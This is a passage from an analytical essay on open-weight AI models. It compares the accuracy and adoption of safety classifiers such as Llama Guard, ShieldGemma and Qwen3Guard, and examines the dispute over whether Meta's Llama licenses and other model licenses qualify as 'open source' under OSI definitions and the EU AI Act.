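These ideas also had sources outside Meta. OpenAI published a paper on its moderation system in 2022, along with a dataset of 1,680 labeled texts. Meta tested Llama Guard on that dataset, and Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI later tested their own classifiers on it. All five companies also used ToxicChat, a dataset from academic researchers. In August 2023, four months before Llama Guard, OpenAI described using GPT-4 to moderate content according to a written policy. OpenAI therefore had its own precedent for gpt-oss-safeguard and did not need to get the idea from Meta.

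Anthropic's published collection of conversations about harmful subjects supplied prompts for Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. This shared material may explain some of the resemblance between the classifiers, since models trained on similar examples tend to learn similar boundaries.

The MLCommons categories had a more visible influence on Meta than on its rivals. Meta replaced its own six categories with them after four months and recommended them in its guide, while Google, IBM and Alibaba each kept their own lists. Meta also influenced MLCommons, which used Llama Guard to grade answers in the first version of its safety benchmark in April 2024.

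The type of product is still specific to Meta. It is a downloadable language model that reads a list of hazards and judges questions and answers separately. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to separate those two tasks. Google, IBM and Alibaba cited this work and compared their own models with it. These citations are good evidence for premise 3, that others adopted the practice because of Meta, although the researchers may have cited the work only because they needed a baseline.

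### How reliable the classifiers are

Published scores depend heavily on how the testers set up a classifier. Google reports an F1 of 0.694 on ToxicChat for the middle-sized ShieldGemma, while Padhi and colleagues at IBM report 0.181 for the same model. IBM gave ShieldGemma only the rule on dangerous content and counted a text as harmful if the model answered "Yes". Google checked all its harm types and chose the cutoff that produced the best score. These differences probably explain most of the gap. A developer who set up ShieldGemma as IBM did would miss many harmful texts, since the model caught only 26% of them across all of IBM's datasets.

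Alibaba's average of 90.0 is also somewhat inflated, because Alibaba used whichever of Qwen3Guard's two modes did better on each dataset. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. A developer usually has to choose one mode in advance. With a single mode for all seven datasets, the average drops to about 86, which is just below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another classifier in the same table, but still well ahead of Llama Guard.

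Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when harmful messages are rare. According to Padhi and colleagues, Granite Guardian can catch 68% of harmful texts if the developer accepts false alarms on about 10% of harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 messages to a homework app are harmful. At this setting, the filter would catch 68 of them, but it would also block 990 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. The developer could reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it would then miss more harmful messages.

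OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) suggests that applying several written policies at once remains hard. The larger model made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts, though the test is deliberately demanding, since a single error under any policy counts as a failure. The company adds that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that OpenAI's own reasoning models may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

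### A filter that anyone can leave out

An attacker running a downloaded model can omit all these tools. Meta, Google and OpenAI all let developers choose whether to use them. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all," to use the safety model's conclusions.

The usual reply is that most developers are not attackers. A company that builds a homework app wants to keep dangerous and embarrassing answers away from children, but it may have neither the data nor the staff to train a filter. A free classifier solves much of that problem. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also run a classifier on its own servers, where customers can't remove it. Meta did this itself, and the menu in its *Llama API Data Commitments* lists moderation as a feature of its hosted Llama service.

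Both arguments are right, because they concern different people. Classifiers reduce accidents and casual misuse in the products most people use, but they do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker with a private copy of the model. They would therefore be a poor reason to release a model that was dangerous in the wrong hands.

The benefit depends on how many developers use these tools, and nobody has a good count. Even Meta can't tell whether a classifier is running beside a downloaded Llama model. Use in research is better documented. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to label harmful content. That choice suggests that researchers no longer turn to Llama Guard by default, at least for languages other than English.

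Cost may keep some willing developers from using safety classifiers. A classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about as much memory as a chat model of the same size, which could double the hardware for a small application. Smaller classifiers need less, and Alibaba's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only two points below its largest on English prompts. But OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning in some recent launches, even though it uses small classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. Few startups would devote that much computing to a component their customers don't see.

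Companies also have their own reasons to publish a classifier. It makes their chat models easier to sell to cautious businesses and shows what their technology can do. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox also cooperate through ROOST, a nonprofit they formed in 2025 to build shared safety tools, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Meta, which started the Purple Llama project for a similar purpose in 2023, is not among the founders Maginative lists.

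### Classifiers for the Muse models

Meta doesn't appear to have released a new safety classifier for its Muse models. In September 2026, the developer page for *Muse Spark 1.3* described coding, agent and image abilities but mentioned no safety classifier. The site's safety menu still linked to the Developer Use Guide and "Llama Protections", Meta's name for the tools that began as Purple Llama. Developers who want a safety classifier from Meta for a Muse model therefore have to use one from the Llama period. The newest Llama Guard dates from April 2025.

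Google has also not kept its text classifier up to date. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) introduced ShieldGemma 2 together with Gemma 3, but ShieldGemma 2 checks only images. In August 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* page still listed text models built on Gemma 2, two generations behind Google's current open-weight models. An old classifier can still check a new model's answers, since it only reads text, but it may not recognize newer attacks. Llama Guard 4 also did particularly badly when Alibaba tested it on the written reasoning that newer models produce.

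Meta's position is stranger still because Muse Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, while Llama Guard, its safety filter, still has the Llama terms. A startup using Muse Glimmer would have to accept a custom license, a list of banned uses and a naming rule only if it added Llama Guard. It could avoid these terms by using Alibaba's Qwen3Guard instead, which was released under Apache 2.0.

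## Who decides what "open source" means

The Apache license for Muse Glimmer counts as open source under the definition the software industry has used since 1998. The Llama license does not, yet Meta described every generation of Llama as open source. If other developers had used the term the same way, Meta would have changed the field's vocabulary as well as some of its licenses.

### Meta's case for a looser term

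In a public letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system that replaced many companies' proprietary ones, and said he wanted open-source AI to become the industry standard in the same way. By August, people had downloaded Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*.

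Meta argued that large language models are so costly and complex that openness should be a matter of degree. It also complained that only a few models met a strict definition and that none of them was state of the art. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, also wanted openness treated as a spectrum and criticized a "one size fits all" approach in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*.

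The advocacy group OpenForum Europe disagreed. Its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describes whether something is open source as a question that has always had a yes or no answer. With a yes or no answer, a startup that finds a program labeled open source knows it can build a business on it without asking anyone. If the label covers many degrees of openness, the startup has to read the license first.

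Regulation made the definition of "open source" matter more. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the nonprofit that maintains the 1998 definition, and its head at the time, Stefano Maffulli, alleged in The Economist that Meta might be "abusing" the term to benefit from lighter rules for open models. Meta had also helped form the AI Alliance, which Gizmodo's *What does open source AI actually mean* describes as a lobbying coalition for Meta's own brand of open-source technology. In California, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI urged the senator behind an AI safety bill to work out a precise definition with OSI.

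### The Llama terms that fail

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) ten criteria for software licenses forbid discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavor (point 6). In 2023, OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that Llama 2's license met neither criterion, because Meta restricted commercial use for some companies and banned certain uses for everyone. OSI had asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2 as open source.

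OSI defends point 6 of its Open Source Definition, which bars restrictions on fields of use, by arguing that nobody can predict what a technology will be good for. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's bans cover controlled substances and critical infrastructure, where OSI thought AI might be highly beneficial. OSI also objects to a clause that requires users to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and can be unjust. By that standard, OpenAI's short usage policy for gpt-oss would be a problem if it were a condition of the license.

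OSI did not dispute Meta's wish to protect itself from competitors. It only objected to the name.

In 2025 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) renewed the complaint about Llama 3 in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It added that the license fails "freedom 0", the freedom to use a program for any purpose, and agreed with the Free Software Foundation's similar verdict on Llama 3.1. OSI wrongly wrote that all the earlier restrictions remained, though Meta had dropped the output ban with Llama 3.1, and that the newer licenses shut out everyone in the European Union, though Meta had excluded them only from the multimodal models. These mistakes don't change the verdict, because the licenses still had the user threshold and the banned uses.

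### What the 2024 definition asks for

The 1998 definition of open source requires a program's source code in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. A language model has no obvious equivalent, so the Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024. The new definition keeps the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. To provide them, a developer must release the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

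How much a developer has to reveal depends on the law that applies to the data. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four cases:

- **Data that anyone may copy and pass on:** The developer must share it.
- **Public data that others can inspect:** The developer must explain where to find it.
- **Data that others can obtain, perhaps for a fee:** The developer must explain where to get it.
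- **Data that the developer cannot share, such as patient records:** The developer must describe it closely enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure.

News reports disagreed about whether the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition requires developers to share their training data. ITPro reported that it does, while BigDATAwire (2024) reported that it does not. BigDATAwire was closer to the definition itself, which requires descriptions of the data and lists of sources. The requirement to share open training data appears only in OSI's FAQ.

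Meta rejected the OSI's definition. A spokesperson said, "There is no single open source AI definition," and argued that earlier definitions did not capture the complexity of modern models (Axios, *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI*, 2024). Meta had not fully disclosed Llama's training data. A complete list of sources would have helped its competitors, and probably also copyright owners with claims against Meta.

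The complexity argument is a reasonable response to the data requirement, but it doesn't address OSI's 2023 complaint. A language model's complexity doesn't require its developer to exclude companies with 700 million users. OSI noted in 2025 that Llama's license already fails the older definition, so the AI definition isn't needed to judge it. Meta later showed with Muse Glimmer that it could release a language model under a standard license.

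Other critics thought the definition too weak. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that it lets developers keep training data secret. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), he accepted that hospitals can't publish patient records, but suggested calling models trained on such data "open weights" instead. OSI replied to such criticism that training data is not source code, and that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. It feared that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

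OSI is probably right that people can modify a model without its training data, since they often fine-tune Llama and Qwen that way. The critics have the better argument about studying models. Without the training data, an outsider can't easily tell whether a model did well on a test because the answers were in that data.

A permissive license is therefore not enough to meet the 2024 definition. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Mistral's Mixtral failed along with Llama 2, even though Mixtral has an Apache license. The five that passed were Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. The volunteers thought BLOOM and Falcon would probably pass under different licenses. OSI stressed that these results were not certifications. DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other models that moved to Apache or MIT in 2025 and 2026 would probably fail, as Mixtral did, because their developers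 disclose so little about training data.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives the term "open source" legal consequences. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and supply information to companies that build on their models. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act waives these three duties for models released under a free and open-source license, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The waiver doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

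The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, shortly before these duties took effect, explain which licenses qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The table compares the guidelines with OSI's 1998 criteria.

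| License term | OSI's criteria for software | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Research use only | Fails | Disqualifies |
| User threshold, as in Llama | Fails | Disqualifies |
| Hosting-revenue clause, as in Kimi K3 | Fails | Disqualifies |
| List of banned uses | Fails | Allowed under conditions |

The European Commission (2025) lists user thresholds among the terms that end the exemption, such as a requirement to get further permission above a certain number of monthly users. It doesn't mention hosting-revenue clauses, but it rules out separate commercial licenses "for specific use cases" and treats payment above a certain scale as monetization, which also ends the exemption.

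The guidelines are less clear on banned uses. One paragraph calls for use without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under the same conditions. A later paragraph allows safety terms if they address a significant risk, are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. The later paragraph is more specific, so it presumably prevails. Meta's ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure might then be allowed, but its exclusion of EU residents from multimodal models would be hard to defend as a proportionate safety term. Meta's download form might be another obstacle, because Meta asks for contact details and the Commission treats the compulsory collection of personal data like a payment unless it serves only the model's security.

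Excluding EU residents didn't exempt Meta from the rules either. A developer that clearly keeps its model off the EU market is not responsible for complying when somebody else brings it there, but only if the exclusion also covers products built on the model. Meta lets companies based outside the EU sell such products to Europeans.

The guidelines gave developers a reason to drop user thresholds, but a weak one for most of the companies in this comparison. The exemption saves paperwork that Google or Meta can easily handle, and it isn't available for the largest models. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter in use for each token (a short piece of text). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the systemic-risk line after about 16 trillion tokens. Willison (2026) records in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* that Moonshot had already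 used about 15 trillion just to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5. K3 is therefore almost certainly over the line, and a different license would not have earned Moonshot the exemption.

Developers' changes don't match the incentive created by the European rule well. If the rule had driven the changes, user thresholds should have disappeared and safety restrictions could have stayed. Google's terms had no user threshold, and it instead removed a list of banned uses that the Commission might have accepted. Moonshot, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta then adopted size or revenue limits that the guidelines rule out.

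The timing is also poor evidence that European rules caused the move to permissive licenses. DeepSeek and Alibaba switched to them for R1 and Qwen3 before the guidelines came out, although the Act was already law. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026, the month the Commission gained the power to impose fines, but did not cite European rules as a reason for the license. In 2025, Meta had also refused to sign the voluntary code of practice for the same rules (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, 2025). The exemption probably matters more to small developers outside Europe, for whom documentation and a representative are real costs.

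### The labels that developers chose

Most other companies with custom licenses did not call their models open source, which suggests that Meta did not set the norm for the term.

| Developer and model | License | Developer's label |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Custom | Open source |
| Google, Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 | Custom | Open |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Open source |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Both open-weight and open source |
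| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Open-weight |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Custom | Open-weight or open |
| Mistral Large 4 | Custom | Open-weight |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Custom | Open-weight |

Google put the phrase "open models" in the title of its first Gemma paper, which let it advertise openness without making a claim about the license. OpenAI could have called gpt-oss open source under the 1998 software definition because the model has an Apache license. It generally used "open-weight" instead, although the "oss" in the name suggests open-source software. DeepSeek called R1 open source. R1's license meets the software definition, but DeepSeek did not release the training data that the AI definition covers.

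Alibaba is the developer most likely to have followed Meta's use of the term "open source". It presented its first Qwen models as open source in August 2023, under the license it had adapted from Llama 2's. But Chinese speakers commonly call any downloadable model *kaiyuan*, the Chinese word for open source, so Alibaba had little need for Meta's example.

The loose use of "open source" persisted with Kimi K3. Willison credits Moonshot AI with never calling the license open source. He also says the company consistently wrote "open weight", which is slightly inaccurate because its launch post used plain "open" throughout, although its model card used "open-weight". The Beijing Municipal Government called the model open source in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), as did Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.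 Lv also described the license as modified MIT, a name that Moonshot had dropped.

In October 2026, two years after Zuckerberg's letter, Meta adopted the term its critics had recommended. It called Muse Spark Open, its largest downloadable model, the most capable American "open-weight" model. The announcement used "open-source" only for Ice Cubes, a social media app on which Meta had tested the model. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

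### An older norm, enforced against Meta

Meta's critics seem to have been enforcing a norm that software developers held long before Llama. OSI publicly objected more than once that Meta had broken a shared rule about how to use the term. People outside OSI agreed, including some who liked the models. Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, told The Economist that his institute loved and celebrated the Llama models but that "they are just not open source."

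The sanctions were mild. OSI can't stop anyone from calling a product open source, as Axios pointed out, and Llama's downloads kept growing during the dispute. In September 2024, participants in OSI's forum were still debating whether to push Meta away or guide it toward compliance, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024).

Losing users is a stronger sanction than criticism, and there is some evidence that restrictive licenses can drive users away. In April 2025 Willison thought Llama's license had become a liability, because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen were now good enough to replace Llama. He had also held back from using the database Redis because of its restrictive license, and was delighted when the company returned to an open-source one that May. Elastic, which had also tightened its terms, had done the same the year before. Meta has not explained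 why it changed its label, so the new brand or the competition may have mattered more than the criticism.

Other developers' behavior is better evidence of the norm. Moonshot and Mistral both wanted commercial restrictions, and both avoided the term "open source", which would have been misleading with those restrictions. Willison's praise for Moonshot also suggests that informed users notice the label and expect companies to use it correctly. Fear of a false-advertising claim could also explain the companies' caution, but this is less likely because Meta has long used the term without any known legal penalty.

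By September 2026, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was arguing about the limits of open-weight models instead. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) doesn't mention Meta. It accepts that open-weight models are useful and give people more choice than closed ones, but argues that they still limit the freedoms to study and modify. Its example is a study in which researchers inserted new information into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorize or forget it, which would have been impossible with weights alone. OSI overstates the contrast when it writes that open-weight developers share only weights, since Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training infrastructure with K3.

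The narrower label preserves the older meaning of "open source", but it doesn't pressure companies to offer better terms. Moonshot could add a hosting-revenue clause to K3 and still earn praise for describing the model accurately.
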